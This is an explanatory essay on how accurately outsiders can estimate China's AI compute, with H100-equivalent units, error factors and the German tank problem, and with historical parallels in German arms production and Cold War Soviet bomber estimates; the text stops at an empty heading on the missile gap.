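# How Accurately Outsiders Can Estimate a Rival Nation's AI Compute

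## AI compute, and what counts as an accurate estimate

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Countries rarely fully disclose how much they have, so governments, research institutes and industry analysts try to estimate a rival's total without access to its records. Most of this work concerns China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and whether the restrictions work depends a good deal on how much compute China has despite them.

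In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute. That unit expresses any AI chip as a fraction or multiple of one Nvidia H100. Zakaria tried to count every source of chips, but the 90% range still ran from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, with the top more than two and a half times the bottom. The article calls the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges", though Zakaria was confident of the order of magnitude.

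Before asking whether 2.8 million is right, it helps to know what it is a number of.

### The chip and the unit

An AI chip does a huge amount of simple arithmetic in parallel, whereas the main processor of an ordinary computer handles many kinds of complicated task, a few at a time. This suits neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots and image generators. *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia?* (Young, 2026) explains that training such a network mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers repeatedly, and that the best chips can do more than a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia, which began with graphics cards for video games, is the dominant supplier.

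Developers first need this capacity to train a model. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the training run of its V3 model, which would keep 2,000 chips busy for about 58 days. Nick Corvino, who cites this number in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, suspects that the real figure was higher. Developers then need chips for inference, which means running the finished model. Every answer takes some computing, so the number of chips limits how many people can use a model at once. Experiments and failed runs also take chips.

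Chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them is not much use. Zakaria converted them by the method of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

An 8-bit operation works on numbers in a low-precision format that developers now use widely for AI. Epoch AI chose the H100 as its reference chip because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *MI300X vs H100*, a comparison page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists spec-sheet peaks of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100 and 2,615 trillion for the MI300X, a competing chip from AMD. The ratio is 1.32, so 100,000 MI300Xs equal 132,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

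The ratios can be far from 1. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the US limits, and it is worth only about 0.15 H100e. Zakaria's count includes nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add up to roughly 224,000 H100e. Fewer than 90,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, would supply the same compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, AMD's 160,000 cards made up 4% of the Chinese market in 2025, which implies some four million cards overall. That total cannot be converted into compute without knowing the mix of models.

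H100e is a theoretical measure that leaves out things that matter in practice, starting with memory. A chip running a model has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, and if memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. The H20 has little arithmetic power but fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference, yet it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 in H100e. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, but Zakaria's conversion treats the two as equal.

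The H100e also leaves out networking. Thousands of chips must exchange results during training, and the H800, an earlier Nvidia model for China, counts as one full H100e because its arithmetic was about the same as the H100's, even though it had slower links between chips. Software is left out as well. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, tested the MI300X for five months and found that its specifications, which suggested a large advantage over Nvidia's chips, did not represent its real performance. Similar doubts apply to the Ascend chips from Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker.

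For China, these faults have opposite effects. The unit probably undervalues China's H20s for inference and may well overvalue its Huawei chips, and it is unclear which effect is larger. The gap between the unit and useful work also changes over time. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6-fold.

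### What belongs in the total

A country's *stock* of compute is everything it holds at a given date, and its *flow* is the amount it adds per month or per year. An estimate of Huawei's annual output is a flow, and Zakaria's 2.8 million is a stock. Stock and flow have both been growing fast worldwide. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

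At growth of 3.3-fold a year, a correct figure for the world's stock of AI compute is too low by a factor of 1.8 six months later. China's share of that stock has been falling, so a figure for China probably goes out of date more slowly, but it is still nearly meaningless without a date. Neither Epoch AI nor Zakaria subtracts chips that have worn out. Epoch AI expects this to matter little because recent chips make up most of the stock.

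A second distinction is between chips inside a country and chips that its companies rent abroad through cloud services. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Zakaria estimates that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's compute, with about one million of the 2.8 million H100e rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Most of the gap between the lowest and highest figures comes from what the estimators chose to count.

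The best definition depends on the purpose. Rented chips provide real computing power, but a foreign government can cut off access to them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of US technology controls, describes a November 2026 rule that closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent US compute in overseas data centres. If the US enforces the rule, the compute available to China could drop sharply even if no chips left the country.

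Finally, some existing chips may be idle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a cluster can take weeks or months to start running after its chips are delivered, and Epoch AI's figures count delivered chips. The second ChinaTalk article estimates the number of chips from the computing work that China's AI services need. It assumes that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time and that only 20% of the whole fleet is at work at any moment. The result was again about 2.8 million H100e, but it would be 5.6 million if 10% of the fleet were at work and 1.9 million if 30% were. The match between the two articles is therefore weaker support than it looks, and Corvino allows that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

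### Who the outsiders are

Intelligence agencies have, in principle, access to the widest range of evidence. They can use reconnaissance satellites, intercepted messages and human sources, and their governments can compel domestic companies to hand over records. Their estimates are hard to check because most stay secret. Official estimates also aren't necessarily more accurate than others. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while two prominent analysts expected 700,000 or more. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain, in which case the gap would again partly reflect different definitions.

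Institutes such as Epoch AI work from public material. To estimate Nvidia's chip sales, they take the company's reported AI computing revenue, split it among chip models using the company's own commentary, and divide by an estimated average price. Trade records sometimes help too. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some figures remain unavailable. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer.

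Industry analysts sell research to investors and chip companies, and have supply-chain contacts that institutes lack. Their evidence is usually private. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Gigawatts measure electric power, so converting this figure to H100e requires assuming a mix of chips.

These groups also rely on one another's data. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and mainly combines the analysts' counts, so its agreement with them on Huawei confirms very little. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart computing capacity by country, and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

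### Error factor, bias and the 90% range

The *error factor* is the estimate divided by the true figure. A factor of 1 means the estimate is exact, 2 means it is double the true figure, and 0.5 means it is half. Ratios are better than differences here because they make errors comparable across quantities of very different sizes, and because doubling and halving the true figure count as equally large errors in opposite directions.

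Here is an invented example. A country's true stock doubles every year, and two foreign agencies estimate it (all stocks in thousands of H100e).

| Year | True stock | Agency A | Error factor | Agency B | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 140 | 0.7 | 280 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 400 | 560 | 1.4 | 600 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 1,120 | 1.4 |

In any single year the agencies are about equally far off. *Bias* is the tendency of errors to fall on the same side over many estimates. One way to measure it is to multiply the error factors together and take the fourth root, since there are four of them. This gives 1.02 for Agency A, which is almost no bias, and 1.45 for Agency B. Agency B is still more useful for some purposes, such as measuring growth. It estimates that the stock grew 7.5-fold over the period, close to the true 8-fold, while Agency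 A estimates only 4-fold.

A *90% range* is an interval that the estimator expects to contain the truth nine times in ten. If Agency B had given ranges from each estimate divided by 1.25 to the estimate times 1.25, all four would have missed the truth. Ranges from half of each estimate to double it would all have contained the truth, but a reader would have learned much less from them. Readers can judge such ranges only over many cases, because a single hit or miss is weak evidence about the estimator.

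Estimators often produce these ranges by simulation. They give each uncertain input, such as a price or a market share, a spread of plausible values. A computer then draws from those spreads thousands of times and calculates a total each time. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the totals. It covers only the uncertainties the estimators included, so a supply channel they overlooked will not widen it. In most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom. The ratio is 2.7 for Zakaria's range for China and 5.5 for the range for smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

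For American companies, one can occasionally calculate an error factor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, for error factors of 1.08 and 0.85. Its estimate for Amazon's in-house chip, the Trainium2, was less accurate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated a total of 2.5 million, partly from satellite images of data centres. A month later Amazon reported 1.4 million, for an error factor of 1.8. A fuller model of the data-centre evidence gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which puts Amazon's figure near the bottom of the range.

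This benchmark is useful but small. Amazon is a listed company in an open country and was not hiding its chips, so it would be surprising if estimates of China's total did reliably better than 1.8.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on the decision. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's customs figures. Applying that share to the world stock of about 20 million H100e that Zakaria used for comparison gives the United States about 14 million. The American lead would then be roughly 8 to 1 at the bottom of Zakaria's range and 3 to 1 at the top. The range is therefore precise enough to show who is ahead, but not whether a given export rule has worked, since the effect of one rule could easily be smaller than the uncertainty.

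No one outside China can yet calculate an error factor for estimates of its total AI compute, because the true figure is unknown to them, so it helps to look at older estimates of foreign weapons. During the Second World War and the Cold War, outsiders also had to estimate a secretive rival's strength from partial evidence, often under political pressure. The true numbers later came out, at least in part, when the Allies captured German government records in 1945 and when the end of the Soviet Union opened archives and made people more willing to talk. Some of the estimates were within a few per cent, and others were wrong by a factor of several. The comparison has limits, because AI chips can be rented by the hour in a neutral country and lose most of their relative value in about three years, which was not true of tanks or bombers. But the older cases provide true figures to check estimates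 against, and the German records are especially complete, with output by month and by model.

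## German arms production, 1939 to 1945

For much of the war, Allied estimates of German arms production were several times too high. In August 1942, American and British intelligence agencies jointly estimated German tank output at 1,550 a month. The records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry show that actual output was 342.

Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how Allied agencies estimated German arms production. One method projected prewar German output forward at rates that British or American industry had achieved. Another multiplied the number of German divisions by standard tables of equipment. Both relied so heavily on assumptions that the estimates were often wrong even in order of magnitude. Agents and prisoners of war supplied masses of contradictory reports. Some were surely accurate, but analysts could not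 tell which, and for any factory they could find a report to support any level of output. So they chose the figure that seemed reasonable. After the quick German victories in Poland and France, a very large figure seemed reasonable, which Ruggles and Brodie blame on a "myth of German invincibility" that Nazi propagandists had built on those campaigns.

An American study from early 1942 shows how the equipment-table method could fail. Analysts in the Research and Analysis Branch of the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a forerunner of the CIA, wanted to know whether supply problems had held back the German army in Russia in 1941. They had so little information that they reconstructed the campaign partly from the New York Times and filled other gaps with US Army practice. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* later compared their results with the diary of Franz Halder,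 chief of the German army's general staff. The analysts had assumed 195 German divisions when there were 141, and 7,540 tanks when there were about 3,200. Their figure for ammunition use in one period in August was eight times too high. Their worst mistake was probably to assume that the Germans had replaced their losses, when the armies had fallen to about half their original strength.

The analysts had also overestimated the number of supply trains by a factor of four or five, so supply and demand roughly balanced in their tables. They correctly concluded that the Germans had suffered local and temporary shortages but no general one.

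### Tyres

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London tried a different method, serial-number analysis, which means inferring how many items a factory made from the numbers stamped on some of them. German manufacturers marked their products with some combination of the maker's name, the date and a serial number, which helped them trace faults and supply the right spare parts. British experts had already collected the markings of about 2,000 tyres from German aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa, but had used them mainly to identify the makers. A few American analysts took over this sample and applied serial-number analysis to it.

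The analysts first had to date the tyres. Each tyre carried a serial number and a two-letter date code that let the maker and dealer, but not the customer, know its age. The analysts assumed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year, so the letter with twelve variants had to be the month. When they sorted a maker's tyres by serial number, the month letters fell into order. If they had too few tyres for that, they looked for words that the month letters could spell. Fulda used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for January to December, and Dunlop used "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards.

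Continental, the largest maker, had a month code that was harder to decipher. Its letters spelled Braunschweig, where the firm had its central offices, but they appeared out of order when the sampled tyres were sorted by serial number. Either the code was an anagram, or the letters stood for the months in the order they appear in the word and Continental gave each month a separate band of serial numbers. The analysts eventually settled this by looking at the gaps between serial numbers. Unused numbers between bands should have made the gaps from one month to the next more variable than the gaps within a month. They were no more variable, so the numbers formed a single continuous series and the code was an anagram.

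The serial numbers were dated, so the analysts could estimate monthly output. About 1,400 tyres gave them figures for nearly every month from 1939 to mid-1943 for five makers, which together produced over 70% of German tyres. The sample was only about 0.3% of all the tyres made, and aircraft tyres were overrepresented because many came from crashed aircraft. They made up almost 60% of the sample but only 15% of production, so the analysts treated aircraft and truck tyres separately. Each major maker's share of the sample then matched its share of estimated output, which would not have happened if the Allies had been much more likely to obtain some makers' tyres than others'.

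A fuller report followed in July 1944, when the sample had grown to more than 11,000 tyres. The report estimated output in early 1943 at 175,500 tyres a month. German records give an average of 186,100 for the whole year, so the error factor was 0.94. Allied agencies using other methods had estimated 900,000 to 1,200,000 a month, about five to six times the recorded average.

### Tanks

The analysts next collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, most of them from captured paperwork such as log books and repair depot records. The highest number would have been a poor guide to total output because the numbering had gaps. Each type of tank had its own series, with the Mark I running from 0 to 20,000 and the Mark II from 20,000 to 30,000. Within a series, a central authority had allotted bands of numbers to the makers, who did not always use them all. Makers also skipped to the next round hundred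 whenever a design changed.

The analysts estimated the size of these gaps from the last two digits. If the makers had used every block of 100 numbers completely, about a quarter of the sample would have fallen in each quarter of a block. What Ruggles and Brodie report is a clear tilt towards the low numbers:

| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
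| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

If the makers always filled the lowest quarter of each block, the Mark II blocks were only about 60% full on average. Assuming that every number in a block was used would then have given a count 1.7 times the true number of tanks, and unused bands would have added to the error. Engines also had serial numbers, which gave an independent check.

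As a precaution, the Germans replaced the names of the assembly firms with three-letter codes after 1940, but they kept the serial numbers in sequence. They were not always careful with the codes. Krupp's works at Magdeburg, for example, filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped "bqo" on the same metal. Government inspectors also kept their old stamp numbers, which helped the analysts match codes with firms.

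The accepted Allied estimate at the time was that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in all. Serial numbers suggested no more than 14,000. For 1942 alone, the accepted figure was about 18,000 and the serial-number figure 3,400. Ruggles and Brodie also compare three single months with the German records:

| Month | Serial numbers | Error factor | Intelligence agencies | Error factor | German records |
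|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1.39 | 1,000 | 8.2 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 0.90 | 1,550 | 5.7 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 0.96 | 1,550 | 4.5 | 342 |

The method's reputation rests partly on a close match between two averages. Wikipedia's *German tank problem* gives average monthly output from June 1940 to September 1942 as 246 by serial numbers and 245 in the German records. These look like plain averages of the three months in the table, which come to 246.7 and 245. If so, they nearly match because one estimate that was 47 tanks too high offsets two that were 27 and 15 too low. The monthly errors of 4% to 39% are a better guide to the method's accuracy, and they are still far smaller than the agencies' errors.

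Gearboxes were easier to analyze than chassis because each type of tank used gearboxes from one or two unbroken series, which left no gaps to measure, though the analysts had to allow for replacement gearboxes. One newly built tank could be enough to update an estimate. By January 1945 the analysts knew how many Panther (Mark V) tanks Germany had built in November 1944.

They had already produced their best-known result, on the Panther tank. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building Panthers in large numbers. The British had two to examine. The Russians had captured one, which dated from about March 1943. Ruggles and Brodie say that the other came from Sicily, but it dated from about February 1944, six months after the fighting there had ended, so it more likely came from the Italian mainland.

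A Panther had 48 rubber-tyred road wheels, and each tyre bore the number of the mould that shaped it. All 48 tyres on the Russians' tank came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared at least three times, so the plant evidently had nine moulds. The tyres on the later tank came from three companies. One company had supplied about 20 of them, with mould numbers up to 77 and an average gap of about 3 between the numbers, so the analysts estimated that it had about 80 moulds. They used the same method for the other two companies.

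To estimate tank output from the number of moulds, the analysts asked British wheel makers how many tyres a mould could produce and set aside a share for replacements. They also calculated the ratio of moulds to monthly output for three other types of tank, using existing estimates of both, and applied it to the Panther. Both methods gave about 270 tanks a month in February 1944, assuming that assembly kept pace with wheel production. The true figure was 276. An error of 2% after so many steps must be partly luck, but the estimate showed the Western Allies that they would meet many more Panthers than they had expected.

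### The mathematics

The step from 77 to about 80 is an example of what statisticians now call the German tank problem. Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N. An enemy captures k of them at random, and the highest number among them is m. The usual estimate of the total is

N = m + m/k − 1

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) gives a short argument for the formula. Suppose the five captured tanks are numbered 23, 61, 94, 140 and 165. The 160 unseen tanks numbered below 165 lie in five gaps of 22, 37, 32, 45 and 24 tanks, an average of 32. There is probably a gap above 165 too, and there is no reason to think it differs from the others, so the best guess is that it also holds 32 tanks. The estimate is therefore 165 + 32 = 197, which matches the formula (165 + 33 − 1).

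Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the formula properly. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(N, k) possible samples, all equally likely. If m is the highest number in the sample, the other k − 1 numbers must come from the m − 1 numbers below it, so

Probability that the highest number is m = C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

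To find the average highest number, multiply each m by its probability and add up the results for every m from k to N. Two identities make this easy. The first is m × C(m − 1, k − 1) = k × C(m, k), and the second is that the values of C(m, k) from m = k to m = N add up to C(N + 1, k + 1). The average is therefore

k × C(N + 1, k + 1) / C(N, k) = k(N + 1) / (k + 1)

In a sample of five tanks out of 197, the highest serial number will on average be 5 × 198 / 6 = 165. Solving for the total, N, gives the average highest number times (1 + 1/k), minus 1, where k is the sample size. An analyst has only one sample and does not know the average, so the estimate uses m, the highest number observed, instead.

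The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many samples it averages out at the true total. The statistician Leo Goodman published it in 1952, and no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. According to France, the variance is

(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2))

The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is the square root of the variance. It is roughly N/k when the sample is a small part of the total, so doubling the number of captured tanks about halves the error, whereas halving the error of an average usually takes four times the data.

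Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* compares the formula with other rules on a sample of 15 tanks out of 271, in which the highest number is 242. Doubling the middle number of the sample and subtracting one gives 231, and doing the same with the average gives 237. Both estimates are impossible because the sample includes tank 242. The formula gives 257.

For the Panther moulds, m is 77 and k is about 20, so the formula gives 77 + 3.85 − 1, or about 80, with a standard deviation of just over 3. The formula assumes that all the numbers in the sample are different. One mould can make several tyres, so some numbers may repeat, but if only 18 of the 20 were distinct, the estimate would still be about 80. Ruggles and Brodie put the probability that any underestimate was smaller than 10% at 13 in 14. Their figure matches a simple calculation. If there had been 88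 moulds, the chance that 20 tyres would all come from the first 77 would be (77/88)^20, or about 7%, which is 1 in 14.

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every possible total instead of a single estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities that reflects what they believed before seeing the serial numbers, and updates it on the sample. Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, work through the case in which all totals are equally likely beforehand. Totals below m then become impossible. The single most likely total is m itself, since a smaller factory would be the most likely to produce exactly that sample, and larger totals become steadily less probable. The mean is

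(k − 1)(m − 1) / (k − 2)

Here are the results for both examples. The last row gives the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true total, starting at the highest number seen.

| | Five tanks (m = 165) | Panther moulds (m = 77, k = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by the formula | 197 | 80 |
| Standard deviation of the formula | 33 | 3 |
| Bayesian median | 195 | 79 |
| Bayesian mean | 219 | 80 |
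| Bayesian 95% range | 165 to 346 | 77 to 88 |

The choice of method hardly matters with a sample of 20 tyres. With five tanks, the Bayesian mean is noticeably higher because a few very large totals remain possible. With one or two tanks, the mean is infinite, so the analyst needs an upper limit on the total from another source.

Estimates can also draw on knowledge from other sources. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, takes three tanks with a highest serial number of 15 and assumes that there are at most 35 tanks in all. The median estimate is 19, and the chance that there are more than 30 is about 7%. Raising the limit to 70 only raises the median to 20, which happens to be the true total. This kind of calculation is useful to a commander who would change plans if the enemy had more than 30 tanks, because it gives the probability of that directly.

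The five-tank example also helps explain why a few serial numbers could outweigh the agencies' estimates. If there had been 1,000 tanks, the chance that all five captured ones would have numbers of 165 or lower would be about 1 in 8,600. To keep believing the figure of 1,000, an analyst would have to be extremely confident in it or doubt that the sample was random.

Goodman tried the method on office furniture at the University of Chicago, where the highest serial number on 31 randomly chosen pieces was 2,787. The formula gives 2,876. His secretary then tracked down the records, and Höhle and Held report that the true number was 2,885.

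### What the method assumes

The formula works only if the numbers run without gaps from a known start and every item is equally likely to turn up. Wartime tanks met neither condition well, and most of the work in London went into finding out how the Germans had numbered their equipment. Clark and colleagues show that if the first number is unknown, the estimate becomes s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers seen. For the five tanks above, that gives 212 instead of 197.

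Captured equipment is rarely a random sample. Simon gives the hypothetical case of older tanks going mostly to fronts where they were harder to capture, which would leave too few low serial numbers in the sample. Goodman devised a test for whether a sample looks uniform, but such a test cannot reveal a whole series of numbers that nobody has seen.

Serial numbers also measure how many tanks were built rather than the number still in service. The 14,000 tanks included those that the Allies and the Russians had already destroyed. Because tanks took time to reach the front, the serial numbers of captured tanks always missed the newest output.

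A rival who knows about the method can defeat it, for instance by assigning serial numbers at random from a much longer list, which the Germans had not done. Makers of AI chips can choose their markings with the method in mind, so it is unclear how well it would work on their chips.

### Where the estimates went wrong

For seven kinds of equipment, Ruggles and Brodie plotted their estimates for each type and year against the German records. More than 90% were close enough to be useful, and all the large errors in the plot were underestimates. This makes sense, because the estimated total leaves out any numbering series that the collectors missed.

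Among the army's weapons, the estimates were worst for the assault gun, a gun mounted on a tank chassis. They were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, for error factors of 0.29 and 0.38. Field teams had neglected assault guns in favour of tanks, and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". The same office made separate estimates for the guns themselves, which reflected the true level of production. The analysts knew that the two sets of figures conflicted but did not adopt the more accurate one.

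In its first report on the V-2 rocket, the office estimated that Germany had made at least 670 by mid-September 1944, when the actual figure was 1,900. The Germans had used many early rockets in tests and numbered them in a separate series, so none of those numbers could turn up in the wreckage in England or Belgium. The office's estimates for the next four periods were all within 17% of actual output, and two were exactly right. The most complete V-2 study used only 25 rockets.

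Some estimates were too high. The estimate for trucks in 1942 was 22% above the official figure, although that figure may have counted only trucks for military use. One estimate for the V-1 flying bomb was much further off. The numbering system on the finished bombs was too complicated to work out from a sample of that size, so the analysts relied on components such as air grids and fuel controls, which gave consistent figures and a steep upward trend. They estimated that Germany had made 13,000 V-1s by the time it launched the first one at England in June 1944, and documents and interviews later pointed to about 12,000. But they estimated another 18,000 for June and July, when the Germans had probably finished no more than 6,000.

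The component counts were correct. German factories were making the parts on schedule, but they had run short of sheet metal and could not assemble the bombs. During the war, the analysts noticed that their figures did not fit the number of launches but could not explain why. Had the V-1 programme lasted longer, the makers of parts would presumably have cut back, revealing the error. The agreement between air grids and fuel controls did not guard against this error, because both parts were made before the assembly stage that the shortage held up.

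### Germany's estimate of the Soviet Union

German intelligence, by contrast, underestimated the Soviet Union. When Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, its planners believed that the Red Army had 2 million men. The true number was over 5 million, which gives an error factor of less than 0.4. On 11 August Halder wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360.

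Part of this second gap came from a failure to foresee mobilisation rather than a miscount. Megargee notes in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that the Soviets had called up 5.3 million more men by 1 July and formed 144 new divisions by 1 August. The Germans had correctly seen that the Red Army was large in the west, and even overestimated the number of units there by 30% to 50%. But they missed how many more men and units the Soviets could raise, and how quickly. Even a correct count of Soviet forces in June would have been a poor guide to their strength in August.

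The number of tanks a country could have also surprised Hitler. According to the German broadcaster DW, someone secretly recorded him talking to the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, when he visited Finland on 4 June 1942. In a passage quoted by the military website We Are The Mighty, Hitler said he would have called anyone crazy who told him that a country could start with 35,000 tanks.

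Megargee attributes the errors to weak intelligence work, overconfidence after the victory over France, and racism. The generals thought the Soviet Union was a rotten state of inferior people that would collapse after one good blow. The Red Army had performed badly in Poland and at first in Finland, and the Germans gave little weight to how quickly it had improved. Allied analysts in 1942 had equally thin evidence about Germany, but they were inclined to believe their rival was enormously strong, and they erred by a larger factor in the other direction.

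Halder had declared the campaign practically won on 3 July. His count changed his mind only briefly, and after his entry of 11 August he went back to expecting German superiority to decide the campaign.

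## Soviet bombers and missiles, 1954 to 1972

After the war, American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many weapons the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union published almost nothing about its forces, foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and the agencies had no captured bombers whose serial numbers they could read. From 1950 the agencies pooled what they knew in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), their formal joint judgements. An NIE on Soviet forces usually looked about five years ahead, and an agency that disagreed could put its own figure in a footnote. For most of the 1950s the US air force, army and navy each supplied the numbers for its Soviet counterpart, and CIA staff combined them into one text.

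Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares these estimates with the forces the Soviets later built. Until September 1961, the agencies' estimates of the number of Soviet long-range weapons were several times too high, and their worst forecast, from December 1957, was more than a hundred times too high. By October 1963 they had started to underestimate the number, and they kept doing so for about six years.

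### The bomber gap

In April 1954 American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and counted at least 12, and perhaps 20, jet bombers of a new type. The Americans called it the Bison and thought it might be able to reach the United States. At the Aviation Day show on 13 July 1955 the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then nine more. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, which Bird and Bird reprint in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, air force analysts reasoned that the Soviets would hardly fly every bomber they owned, so they doubled the total of 28.

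Analysts based the rest of the forecast on the only factory that made Bisons, a plant at Fili, in Moscow, where attachés could hear and often see the new planes take off. The planes flew to a nearby air base and never came back, so the attachés could not mistake a landing for a takeoff. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German wartime reconnaissance photographs and attachés' reports of extensions, then inferred how many planes an efficient factory of that size could make.

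They then applied the learning curve, a rule from American aircraft companies that workers get faster at a predictable rate as they gain experience. Usually, each doubling of the total number built cuts the labour per plane by about a fifth. The hundredth plane then takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first, so the same workforce can build planes more than four times as fast. The air force also assumed that Fili worked two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak. The result was about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, the figure in the 1956 NIE. At one point the air force expected 600 to 800 Bisons alone.

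Analysts had observed some of these inputs, but they guessed the shifts, the efficiency and the second plant. Kaplan argues that they found these guesses believable because of a separate belief about Soviet aims. American targeting studies had found that an attacker would need around 500 bombers to hit all the targets the Soviets supposedly wanted to hit.

The challenge came from an economics division of the CIA. The division had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but it was responsible for estimating Soviet military spending, and it used that to ask for the bomber data. Its staff, who knew a lot about factory markings, noticed in the attachés' long-range photographs that the Bisons' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The air force had assumed that Fili built Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers suggested batches of five.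 Another marking showed when each plane was made. About as much time had passed between planes 22 and 24 as between planes 24 and 31, which left no time to build six more planes.

The air force replied that the sample was too small. That objection is weak if the photographs were close to a random sample. With full batches of ten, each photographed plane would have had an even chance of falling in the first half of its batch, and the chance that ten different planes would all do so is below 1 in 1,000. Batches of five implied half the production rate, which was inconsistent with the two shifts and the second plant. The 28 planes seen at the air show were either all the Soviets had or, as some analysts later speculated, a smaller number that flew past twice. Nobody has confirmed the second theory.

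Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, including Bisons. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers, so the projections were too high by a factor of about 5. The error for tankers was larger. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 by 1959, though the Soviet air force had never refuelled a plane in flight, and it ended up with about 70. The agencies had dropped their high bomber figures by 1958. Kaplan thinks the argument ended only when people began to worry about Soviet rockets instead. Garthoff gives more credit to the CIA's analysis of aircraft factories in photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956.

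While the agencies were overestimating long-range bombers, they underestimated medium bombers, which could reach Europe and much of Asia but could not reach the United States and return. They expected the medium bomber force to level off at about 700 in 1958, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many. Garthoff attributes both errors to mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one's own side would do in its place. American planners cared most about bombing across oceans and assumed that the Soviets did too, but Soviet generals faced American and allied air bases near their borders.

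### The missile gap

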